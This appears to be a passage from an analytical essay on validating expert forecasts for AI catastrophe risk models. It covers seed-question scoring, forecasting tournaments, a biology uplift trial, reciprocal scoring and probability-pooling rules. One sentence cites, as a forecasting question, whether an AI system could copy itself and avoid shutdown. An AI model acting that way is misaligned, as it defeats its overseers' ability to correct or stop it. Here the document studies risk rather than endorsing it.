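The weights can change a lot depending on which seeds the analyst uses. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes a 23-seed study of how radioactive material disperses in the air, in which one expert's weight varied from about 40% to 100% depending on which single seed the analyst removed. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, seven of the 20 experts could each get either no weight or all of it, depending on which 13 of the 16 seeds the analyst used. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests validate the method and not any particular set of weights. A validator has to judge a particular set, and so should ask to see how the weights change when the analyst removes each seed in turn.

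There is some evidence that the classical model also improves best guesses, which matter to a model like the one for grid attacks. The classical model doesn't score experts on how close their medians are to the truth, but a simple average of the experts' own medians had errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the medians of performance-weighted distributions. Its errors were 1.46 times as large as those of the medians of equally weighted distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging whole distributions, and the weights added a factor of only about 1.13, on the same seeds used to set them.

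Cooke or one of his co-authors helped conduct most of the favourable tests. Two other researchers, Lin and Cheng, used Clemen's approach in two analyses. They found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies in the first, but no significant difference across 40 in the second. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's figures don't match those from the standard software. The data are public, so a sceptical validator can rerun the comparison.

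### How much ten questions can reveal

Most of these studies used about ten seeds, which is enough to catch an expert like B but few others. Cooke simulated a severely overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 60% of the time. On ten seeds, this expert scores below 0.05 only 54% of the time and has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated expert. With five seeds, the figures are 36% and 24%. It takes 17 seeds for the overconfident expert's average score to fall below 0.05. If the ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, which is still too low, even 50 seeds aren't enough to reliably distinguish the expert from a perfectly calibrated one.

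Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane now advise at least 15 if the experts have a full day and no more than 35 target questions.

With so few seed questions, the differences between experts might be mostly luck, because someone was tired or happened to have read about one of the seeds. Cooke and colleagues tested this by scrambling the panels in 49 studies. They created imaginary experts by combining one panellist's answer to the first seed with another's to the second and so on, until they had used every answer. They did this 1,000 times for each study. If the differences were just luck, the real panels would look like the scrambled ones. But if some experts are consistently bad, scrambling spreads their bad answers across the panel and lowers the scores of the good experts. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in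 95% of its scrambled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such cases.

That is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at this kind of question. The researchers also estimate that the differences might be just noise in about a fifth of the studies. Weighting experts unequally in those panels would only add instability.

### Whether seeds resemble the real questions

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe reject unequal weights more generally. They doubt that anyone can build a valid and reliable measure of expertise to base the weights on, so they expect little benefit from them. Cooke answered in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that their evaluation had not used the large public record of how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe replied in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), arguing in its subtitle that only experimental evidence will settle the matter.

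The two sides partly address different questions. The public record shows that people who do well on some seeds tend to do well on others. Bolger and Rowe doubt that doing well on seeds predicts doing well on targets. Splitting the seeds differently can't resolve that doubt, because analysts choose seeds for having known answers and targets for lacking them.

The answers to target questions occasionally become known. In a Dutch study of property investment, the seeds were published office rents in large cities and the targets were rents for one firm's own buildings, which the analysts collected a year later. When Cooke set the weights on the first half of the 31 figures and tested them on the second, performance weighting scored 0.35 for accuracy, compared with 0.18 for equal weighting, and its ranges were much narrower. This is encouraging, but the seeds and targets were both rents in Dutch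 cities and so were closely related.

A study of space debris went less well. The analysts asked for the number of tracked fragments added in particular years between 1961 and 1986, to judge forecasts for the next ten years. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge, so they assumed steady growth, but the true numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens consider these seed questions badly chosen. In another study, on how radioactive material moves through soil, every expert scored terribly and so did every combination of them, because weighting can only favour the better experts on a panel and none of these experts was good.

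Cooke and Goossens defend seed questions by asking sponsors whether an expert who was overconfident and inaccurate on them should have as much influence as one who was informative and accurate. Most people would say no if the seeds are close to the target questions. The answer changes if the seeds test general knowledge, and Cooke and Goossens cite evidence that performance on almanac questions doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field. They say that if nobody can find relevant seeds, the analyst should give up on a performance-based answer and either report the range of opinion or give each camp an equal share. Finding relevant seeds is therefore the main difficulty in applying the method to AI catastrophe.

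The format of the test questions also has to match that of the questions the experts will be relied on to answer. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect that skill at one kind of estimate carries over to another. They mention two studies in which experts who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

### Small probabilities escape the test

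The classical model uses seed questions to check whether true values fall between an expert's 5th and 95th percentiles as often as they should. Even perfectly relevant seed questions show almost nothing about the expert's judgment of values outside that range, which is the judgment that matters most for catastrophe.

Suppose two experts say that the damage from a regional blackout has a 5th percentile of $10 billion, a median of $40 billion and a 95th percentile of $90 billion. One thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that the damage exceeds $1 trillion, and the other thinks 1 in 5,000. If their answers to the seed questions also match, they get the same score and the same weight, and the combined distribution won't reflect either view of the trillion-dollar loss. If nobody on the panel gave an answer outside the $10 billion to $90 billion range, the standard method extends every distribution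 past the highest answer by 10% of that range, to $98 billion, and so assigns zero probability to a trillion-dollar loss. This cutoff is the analyst's convention, and a validator who finds it in a catastrophe model should have it changed.

The most disputed inputs are probabilities of events, such as the 1 in 400 chance that an attack succeeds, rather than quantities like these. Cooke devised a version of his method for event probabilities, but according to Hanea and Nane hardly anyone has applied it, and it needs many more seeds. An analyst can avoid the formal problem by asking experts for percentiles of the number of successes in 4,000 serious attempts. The matching seeds would then be small rates that somebody has already measured. Measuring a rate near 1 in 400 takes thousands of cases, so such seeds come from fields where failures are common enough to count.

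The alternative is to score the expert's small probabilities directly, using independent events that the expert considers very unlikely. If each event really had a 1% chance of happening, the probability that none had happened would fall below 5% only after 299 cases (ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) is 298.1). This is the same as the number of years without a catastrophe needed at a 1% annual risk.

Unlike the years, the cases could be 299 different questions in a single questionnaire. Answering them at one minute each would take about five hours, and Cooke and Goossens report that experts tire after two hours.

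Observing 299 cases without an event would only rule out a rate of 1%. Ruling out 1 in 400, which would favour the expert who said 1 in 4,000, would take 1,197 such cases. An expert who is exactly right can also fail. If the true rate is 1 in 400, there is only a 47% chance of seeing no events in 299 cases, and after even one event the validator needs more cases to rule out 1%.

The cases must also be independent. If 300 electricity companies run the same control software and all get through the same year unharmed, they do not count as 300 separate trials, because one flaw in that software could have brought many of them down together. Ten seeds are far too few for this exercise, because even at a true rate of 1 in 400, all ten cases would pass without an event about 97.5% of the time.

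### Reading a bad score and a good one

A bad score is more informative than a good one. If an expert has B's pattern on seeds close to the target questions, the validator can conclude that the expert's ranges are probably too narrow and ask the modellers to widen them or run the model without that expert. The counts are more useful here than the score because they show what kind of mistake the expert makes. B missed equally often on both sides, so there is no reason to move B's central estimates up or down. By contrast, in one study of how radioactive particles settle on surfaces, all but one of the 14 true values lay above the equally weighted panel's medians. A grid expert who underestimated measured intrusion success rates as consistently may well have underestimated the chance of a blackout too.

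But a bad score doesn't show that a particular estimate is wrong. B could give poor ranges on the test questions and still be right that one attack in 4,000 succeeds.

A good score justifies some trust in the expert's ranges for quantities like those in the seed questions, but much less in the expert's small probabilities. If there were only ten seed questions, even trust in the ranges should be moderate. Suppose half of all experts are well calibrated and half are severely overconfident in Cooke's sense. With ten seed questions, 46% of the overconfident experts would pass by scoring above 0.05. Even if every well-calibrated expert passes, nearly a third of those who pass will be severely overconfident.

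The validator also has to decide whether scores like these should affect the model's result. Suppose A is the expert who said 1 in 4,000 and B the one who said 1 in 400. Giving A all the weight puts the expected loss from grid attacks at $50 million a year, below the regulator's limit of $100 million, while equal weights put it at $275 million. The experts' scores on ten questions about something else would then determine the regulator's decision. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the equally weighted combination is acceptably accurate on the seed questions. Where the choice of weights changes the decision, the modellers should report both results, and should have to show that the seed questions are relevant to rare successes before anyone relies on the lower result.

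## Finding test questions relevant to AI catastrophe

An analyst can score grid engineers on measured failure rates, but nobody has measured how often AI-assisted attacks cause regional blackouts. Any seed question for that estimate therefore has to use a quantity that is only partly similar, and the validator has to judge how similar it is.

### What makes a seed relevant

A good seed question concerns the same causal step as the estimate it tests. An expert who can predict how quickly AI systems will get better at finding software flaws may know nothing about how operators restore power. The question should also require the same kind of reasoning as the estimate. Predicting next year's best score on a benchmark usually means extending a trend, whereas predicting whether an attack on a power grid will succeed depends partly on anticipating how the defenders will respond. The answer has to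 become known soon, preferably before anyone relies on the risk model. The expert also must not already know the answer, which rules out published results in the expert's own field and, for a simulated expert, almost anything written before the language model's training ended.

No common type of question meets all these conditions. The table ranks four types, from best to worst, by how well they test an expert's estimate of how much AI would help attackers succeed.

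| Type of question | Example for the grid model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised uplift trial | Share of novices who get past the first stage of an attack on a mock control network, with and without AI | Trials are rare and expensive, and the defenders aren't real |
| Intermediate step of the model | Share of authorised test intrusions at utilities that reach the control system | Companies seldom publish the results |
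| Incident count | Attacks on utilities that a named agency records next year | Reporting habits change, and a count of attempts is little help with their success |
| Benchmark score | Best AI score on a hacking benchmark by December | Many steps separate the score from any harm |

The order depends on the parameter. Incident counts would come first for the number of attempts a year, and benchmark scores would come first for the date by which an AI system can do a given task.

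Two biology experiments illustrate how far a benchmark can be from a harmful result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based questions from about 5% to over 17%. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues put novices in a laboratory and found that language models made no significant difference to how many finished the main tasks. An expert who forecast the first result perfectly could still have been badly wrong about the second.

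*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) measures a question's relevance by how far its answer would move people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A forecaster gives the probability of some earlier event, then estimates the risk of extinction if it happens and if it doesn't. An event that would change the estimate greatly but almost certainly won't happen gets a low value, because the expected change is small.

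In an example the Forecasting Research Institute gives from a related project, a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and the chance of the earlier event at 20%. If the event happens, the risk estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). If we measure uncertainty by entropy, the standard measure in information theory, learning whether the event happens would reduce the forecaster's uncertainty about the catastrophe by about 5% on average.

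McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative these were, and the researchers compared a subset with popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. The most informative question overall asked about large-scale deaths from AI, followed by an ineffectual response, by 2050. It reached only 6.3% of the maximum, and the best question from the websites reached 0.28%. The 2050 question is informative because the events it describes are so close to the catastrophe itself, but for the same reason a validator can't wait for the answer.

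These scores measure how much a question's answer would change an estimate, not how well the question tests forecasters. If everyone on a panel gives mass deaths from AI next year a probability near zero, a year without them will barely distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

The institute's project on people from opposite extremes looked for questions whose answers could be known by 2030 and would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people discuss far more often, did not seem to be strong candidates. Even with excellent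 test questions, a validator should therefore expect most of the disagreement about AI catastrophe to remain.

### What the persuasion tournament could test

In the institute's 2022 contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same people answered both kinds of question. Between June and October, 169 participants forecast the answers to 172 questions, some due within two or three years and others running to 2100. The organisers hoped to find out whether people who forecast the early questions accurately tended to favour one view on the distant ones.

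The AI experts and superforecasters were still far apart after four months of debate. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, puts the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. For a disaster in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results, including those for four questions on AI progress. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The fourth was about whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and one did in July 2025.

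| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results were far from independent, because much of each surprise came from AI systems in general improving faster than most people expected. Treated as a single observation, the results are between two and four times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns gives a factor of about 65, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

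On the climate questions, by contrast, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters' median forecast of $4.50 was closer than the experts' $3.50. The experts were also less accurate about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own technologies, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

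Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Such rules do well on slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that don't happen, which many of the questions concerned. A validator who scores an AI panel should also score these two rules on the seed questions. An expert who can't beat the no-change rule hasn't demonstrated any skill at predicting change, which is most of what a catastrophe model needs from experts.

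The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. But there were few questions and the participants' scores were close together, so this doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for judging catastrophe. The participants most and least concerned about AI also largely agreed about the near future, and where their forecasts matched, the outcomes can't favour either group. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the organisers' finding of surprisingly high agreement between these groups on 45 shorter-run indicators. Karger and colleagues likewise report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

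A validator can guard against this by asking a panel's optimists and pessimists to forecast a long list of candidate seeds, and keeping mostly those on which they differ. The tournament's next batch of questions, which resolves in 2030, includes at least one of this kind. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, so the answer unfortunately depends on one man's opinion. The experts put the probability that he will at 9%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

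### Capabilities that arrived years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biorisk survey tested its participants sooner than planned. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, then revised their estimates for each of 13 capabilities that language models might gain. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% under certain capabilities.

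One of the conditions behind the 1.5% was a scenario in which an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why experiments go wrong. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

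Events soon contradicted the participants' forecast of when the capability would arrive, but nobody can score their forecast of the risk once it existed. The timing error is weak evidence against the 1.5%, because judging how fast language models will improve takes different knowledge from judging what a malicious person could do with one. The error is much stronger evidence against the 0.3%, which was consistent with the 1.5% only while such models seemed years away.

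After August 2025, the institute asked a panel of 77 people about nearly the same outcome, defined slightly more broadly to also count $1 trillion in damage. Their median was again 0.3%, although one would expect estimates for 2028 to rise once the news was out. Since the comparison is between two panels, it can't show that anybody broke a commitment. The later respondents may also have counted on safeguards to reduce the risk. The 2025 experts had put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. Still, a validator who relied on the 1.5% would want to ask some of the original experts whether that was now their estimate.

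### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues is probably the closest thing yet to a good seed for a biological risk model. The panel of 77, made up of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, had been recruited to forecast its results and did so before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the exercise in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

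Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time, without their usual safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that together modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

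| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.8 |

Some of these misses could be luck. If the true success rate with the internet alone had been 12%, five or fewer successes among 76 people would have happened about 9% of the time. The forecast for the other group was much worse. Four or fewer successes among 77 people would happen about once in a million trials at a true rate of 27%, and about once in 280 even at the superforecasters' 16%.

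Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, but warn that the groups were small and the comparison noisy. Their ranking is right for the success rates, but a risk model's uplift parameter is often the ratio between those rates, and the ranking is less clear for the ratio. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every ratio in the table. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' 1.3 is the closest to that estimate, although dividing one median by another is crude because the median of the individual ratios could be different. A validator should decide which quantity to score before the results come in, because otherwise the modellers could choose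 the one that favours their preferred experts.

Like the panel, the trial's organisers expected too many people to succeed. They planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures were more favourable to AI. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and those growing cells succeeded about six days sooner, so someone who had forecast "a modest benefit" could reasonably claim to have been right.

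Parry and colleagues scored each respondent on 12 questions with known outcomes. A respondent who misjudged how hard the tasks were would probably have gotten several answers wrong for that reason alone, so 12 questions about 12 separate trials would be far more informative.

The trial also covered only part of what a biological risk model needs. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants were paid novices rather than determined attackers. The language models dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

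### Stating the update in advance

Parry and colleagues also asked how different trial results would change their respondents' estimates of an epidemic. By the conditional rule from the coherence tests, an expert's present estimate is the average of the estimates for each possible result, weighted by how likely the expert thinks that result is. Nobody can check the estimates of the catastrophe, but the trial's result will test the weights, so part of the present estimate is testable.

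Suppose a laboratory plans a trial in which novices attack a mock control network. Call the effect of AI large if it at least doubles the share who get past the first stage. The two grid experts might answer like this:

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large effect | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that a real attack succeeds, if the effect is large | 0.35% | 0.045% |
| Chance that a real attack succeeds, if it isn't | 0.10% | 0.02% |
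| Weighted average | 0.25% (1 in 400) | 0.025% (1 in 4,000) |

If the trial finds no large effect, the first expert should lower their estimate to 1 in 1,000 and the second to 1 in 5,000, which narrows the gap between them from tenfold to fivefold. The second expert also gains some credibility, because they gave this result an 80% chance and the first expert gave it 40%.

Before anyone pays for the trial, the validator can check whether it could settle the regulator's decision. The two experts would expect annual losses of $200 million and $40 million if there is no large effect, and $700 million and $90 million if there is one. Either way, they would remain on opposite sides of the regulator's $100 million limit, so the trial can't settle the decision unless one of them changes a conditional estimate. It may still be worth running for other reasons.

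Writing the answers down beforehand also prevents people from explaining away an unwelcome result. After the laboratory trial, for instance, a worried expert could say that the novices hadn't used the language models well. This objection has some support, since 40% of the people with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better at growing cells, the only task where enough people succeeded to allow the comparison. An expert who thinks poor use would make the trial uninformative should say so in advance, by giving nearly the same estimate for every result.

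In the real exercise, the respondents treated such trials as informative. When they imagined a repeat in 2026 in which 25% of people with language models succeeded and 5% of the others did, their median estimate of the risk of an epidemic in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, the estimate was 1.3%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. Most of the remaining risk presumably came from things the trial didn't measure.

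Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the results of the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly everyone had expected language models to help more than they did, so a validator would want to know why nine respondents raised their estimates. They may have had good reasons, such as news about more recent models, but those reasons should be recorded.

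A validator who had each respondent's answers could also check them against the conditional rule. Someone who says that a strong result would raise their estimate and a weak one would leave it unchanged has made a mistake, unless they are certain the result will be weak. This mistake is easy to make because people tend to think of their current view as what they would believe if nothing surprising happened.

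The 15 people who had forecast the trial best still disagreed widely about epidemics. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. The middle half of the full panel's first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The best forecasters' median of 0.18% was lower than the panel's 0.3%, but the difference is small compared with either range.

### Scoring people on one another's answers

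When a question won't be answered in time, some researchers have tried using other people's forecasts in place of the answer. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide good forecasters into separate groups and pay each person according to how closely they predict another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and aim for the truth, the best way to predict them is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

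To test the idea, the researchers asked 1,284 people to forecast ten short-term quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They promised one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. They told a control group that nobody would score their forecasts. On the main measure, the two groups promised prizes were equally accurate, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the group promised prizes for accuracy did slightly better than the group promised prizes for matching the superforecasters.

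So reciprocal scoring can get people to make an effort. But these participants were predicting a panel with a proven record on this sort of question, and no panel has such a record on AI catastrophe.

The main objection is that the method rewards conformity. In the researchers' example, three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all work carefully and say 500 million, but they could also do a quick search and all say 100 million, or do nothing and all say zero. In each case, no forecaster gains by being the only one to change their answer. The researchers argue that the lazy outcomes disappear if at least one forecaster is known to work hard and everyone believes that careful work leads to the same answer. But on AI risk, careful people have worked for months and reached very different answers.

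Their more formal model makes the pressure explicit. Each forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π, and the best forecast is

(α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

When forecasters expect the others to be unbiased, the two terms are equal and they do best by reporting what they believe. Otherwise, their best forecast moves towards what they expect the others to say. Suppose an expert has investigated grid attacks, believes that 1 in 50 would succeed, and expects everyone else to say 1 in 400. With equal weights on a logarithmic scale, the expert's best answer is about 1 in 140, so the panel loses much of the information it hired the expert to provide.

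Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so a forecaster who knows it has good reason to use it. This works for facts that others can look up, but it doesn't help an expert whose knowledge comes from years of experience or a classified briefing.

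The researchers also had two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predict how various policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only 15%. Despite their close agreement, both teams underestimated deaths. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and nearly three times that many people had died by the end of September.

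In the persuasion tournament, participants gave their own long-range forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say. This design is better because people can score well without misreporting their beliefs. Conformity becomes a problem again if an analyst treats the high scorers as the most credible. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

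Those figures may not mean that the best judges are the least worried, because superforecasters outscored experts only by being better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom know one another and have discussed forecasts for years. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts. Karger and colleagues also found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. This is only indirect evidence about AI, because the error was about other people's views.

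A validator can still use such predictions without turning them into scores. In the earlier panel of nine, eight experts gave about 1 in 400 and the ninth gave 1 in 60. If the ninth correctly predicted that the others would say about 1 in 400, this expert knows the common view and rejects it, and the validator should find out why. If the ninth expected everyone to say 1 in 60, this expert is more likely to have misread the question.

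## Combining experts who disagree

Experts on a panel will usually still disagree after all these checks, but most risk models need a single probability or distribution. Modellers get one by applying a pooling rule, a formula that combines the experts' answers. When experts disagree about a rare catastrophe, applying a different rule to the same answers can change the result twentyfold.

### Five rules and what they assume

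The linear pool is the ordinary average:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Averaging the experts' probabilities suits an analyst who thinks one of the experts is right but can't tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a person who knows nothing about a subject and has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another. If each expert is equally likely to be the one to trust, the probability is 5.5%, halfway between the two. The analyst can also weight the average, for instance by the experts' scores on seed questions.

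The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. It makes sense if most of the panel is roughly right and the extreme answers are mistakes, such as misplaced decimal points.

The geometric mean of the probabilities is the nth root of their product, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n). It treats errors as multiplicative, so an expert is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Its flaw is that the answer depends on whether the analyst averages the chances that an event will happen or the chances that it won't. In an example from *aggregating forecasts*, Alice gives an 80% chance of rain and Bob gives 99%. The geometric mean is 89%. The geometric mean of their chances of no rain, 20% and 1%, is 4.5%. The two results add up to 93.5%, so the analyst has to rescale them to total 100%.

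The log-odds pool avoids this by averaging odds, where the odds o are p/(1 − p):

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Alice's odds are 4 to 1 and Bob's are 99 to 1. The pooled odds are about 20 to 1, or a 95.2% chance of rain, and pooling their odds of no rain gives the matching 4.8%. For small probabilities, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so this rule gives nearly the same result as the geometric mean of the probabilities.

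The log-odds pool also gives the same result whether the analyst pools before or after updating on new evidence, provided the experts agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose two experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 50% and 1%, and both consider a test result ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming. The log-odds pool gives about 50% in either order. The linear pool gives 77% if the analyst pools first and 50% if the experts update first.

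Some statisticians consider this a strong argument for the log-odds pool, but it assumes the experts' weights stay fixed. The test result is also evidence about the experts, because the first one thought it more likely. If the result had a 50% chance of appearing before a catastrophe and a 5% chance otherwise, the first expert in effect gave it a probability of 27.5% and the second about 5.5%. Reweighting the experts in proportion to these probabilities, to 83% and 17%, brings the linear pool to 77% whether the analyst pools or updates first. So the log-odds pool with fixed weights suits a panel whose credibility shouldn't change with the evidence, and the linear pool suits one where the analyst is still learning which experts to believe.

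Extremising raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, on the assumption that the experts hold different pieces of evidence. If two forecasters both start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that justifies 90%, their evidence together justifies odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%. Any kind of average leaves them at 90%. But if both read the same report, 90% was correct and extremising makes the pooled estimate overconfident.

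### One panel, five answers

Five experts give the probability of a catastrophe as 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The table shows the combined probability under each rule, and how it changes when the analyst leaves out the highest or lowest estimate.

| Rule | All five | Without the 50% | Without the 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 11.2% | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| Median | 1% | 0.55% | 3% |
| Geometric mean | 0.48% | 0.15% | 2.2% |
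| Log-odds pool | 0.55% | 0.15% | 2.6% |
| Log-odds pool, extremised (power 2.5) | 0.00023% | 0.000009% | 0.012% |

The linear pool of the five experts' probabilities is 11.2%. It would still be 10% if everyone except the most worried expert had said zero.

The least worried expert has a similarly large influence on the log-odds pool. Leaving that person out raises the result almost fivefold. A low answer can also pull the result down without limit. If the lowest expert said 0.00001% instead of 0.001%, the log-odds pool would fall from 0.55% to 0.22%, while the linear pool would hardly change. An answer of exactly zero would make the log-odds pool zero, whatever the other four experts thought.

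The median is less sensitive to extreme answers at either end, but with so few experts and such wide gaps between their answers, it still changes a lot when any one expert is removed. The extremised figure is lower than the lowest expert's answer, which is a good reason to be suspicious of extremising here.

### Which rule predicts best

Researchers have compared the rules on questions whose answers are known. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled forecasts by 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The extremised log-odds pool did best, and the plain log-odds pool beat both the average and the median. In 1978 David Seaver had tested 11 groups of four people on 100 general-knowledge questions and found little difference between the average and the log-odds pool.

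A larger comparison used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The table gives Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.128 | 0.114 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.130 | 0.116 |
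| Log-odds pool, extremised (power 2.5) | 0.131 | 0.115 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 |

The weighting of forecasts mattered more than the choice of rule, because the worst rule with extra weight on recent forecasts beat the best rule without it. The geometric mean probably came first because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes", and this rule happens to give lower answers. Its lead disappeared in a later rerun. Extremising did noticeably worse on a second measure, the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

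On ordinary questions, then, the log-odds pool has a modest advantage over the linear pool. It's doubtful that this advantage carries over to rare catastrophes. The Metaculus data contained no probabilities below 1%, so two of the five experts above couldn't have entered their answers. When every forecast lies between 10% and 90%, the two rules typically differ by less than three percentage points.

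The Brier score also barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. If an event has a 1% chance, someone who says 0.1% can expect a score only about 0.00008 worse than someone who says 1%. The score gap between the linear and log-odds pools on Metaculus was over 70 times as large, so it must have come almost entirely from less extreme probabilities.

Extreme answers are also harder to interpret on AI catastrophe than on geopolitical questions. A practised forecaster who gives 1% on a geopolitical question has usually learned from feedback when such confidence is justified. On AI catastrophe, the difference between 0.1% and 0.001% may reflect real knowledge or the answer format, since changing the format moved the public's median estimate of extinction by six orders of magnitude. The log-odds pool gives the difference the same weight in both cases.

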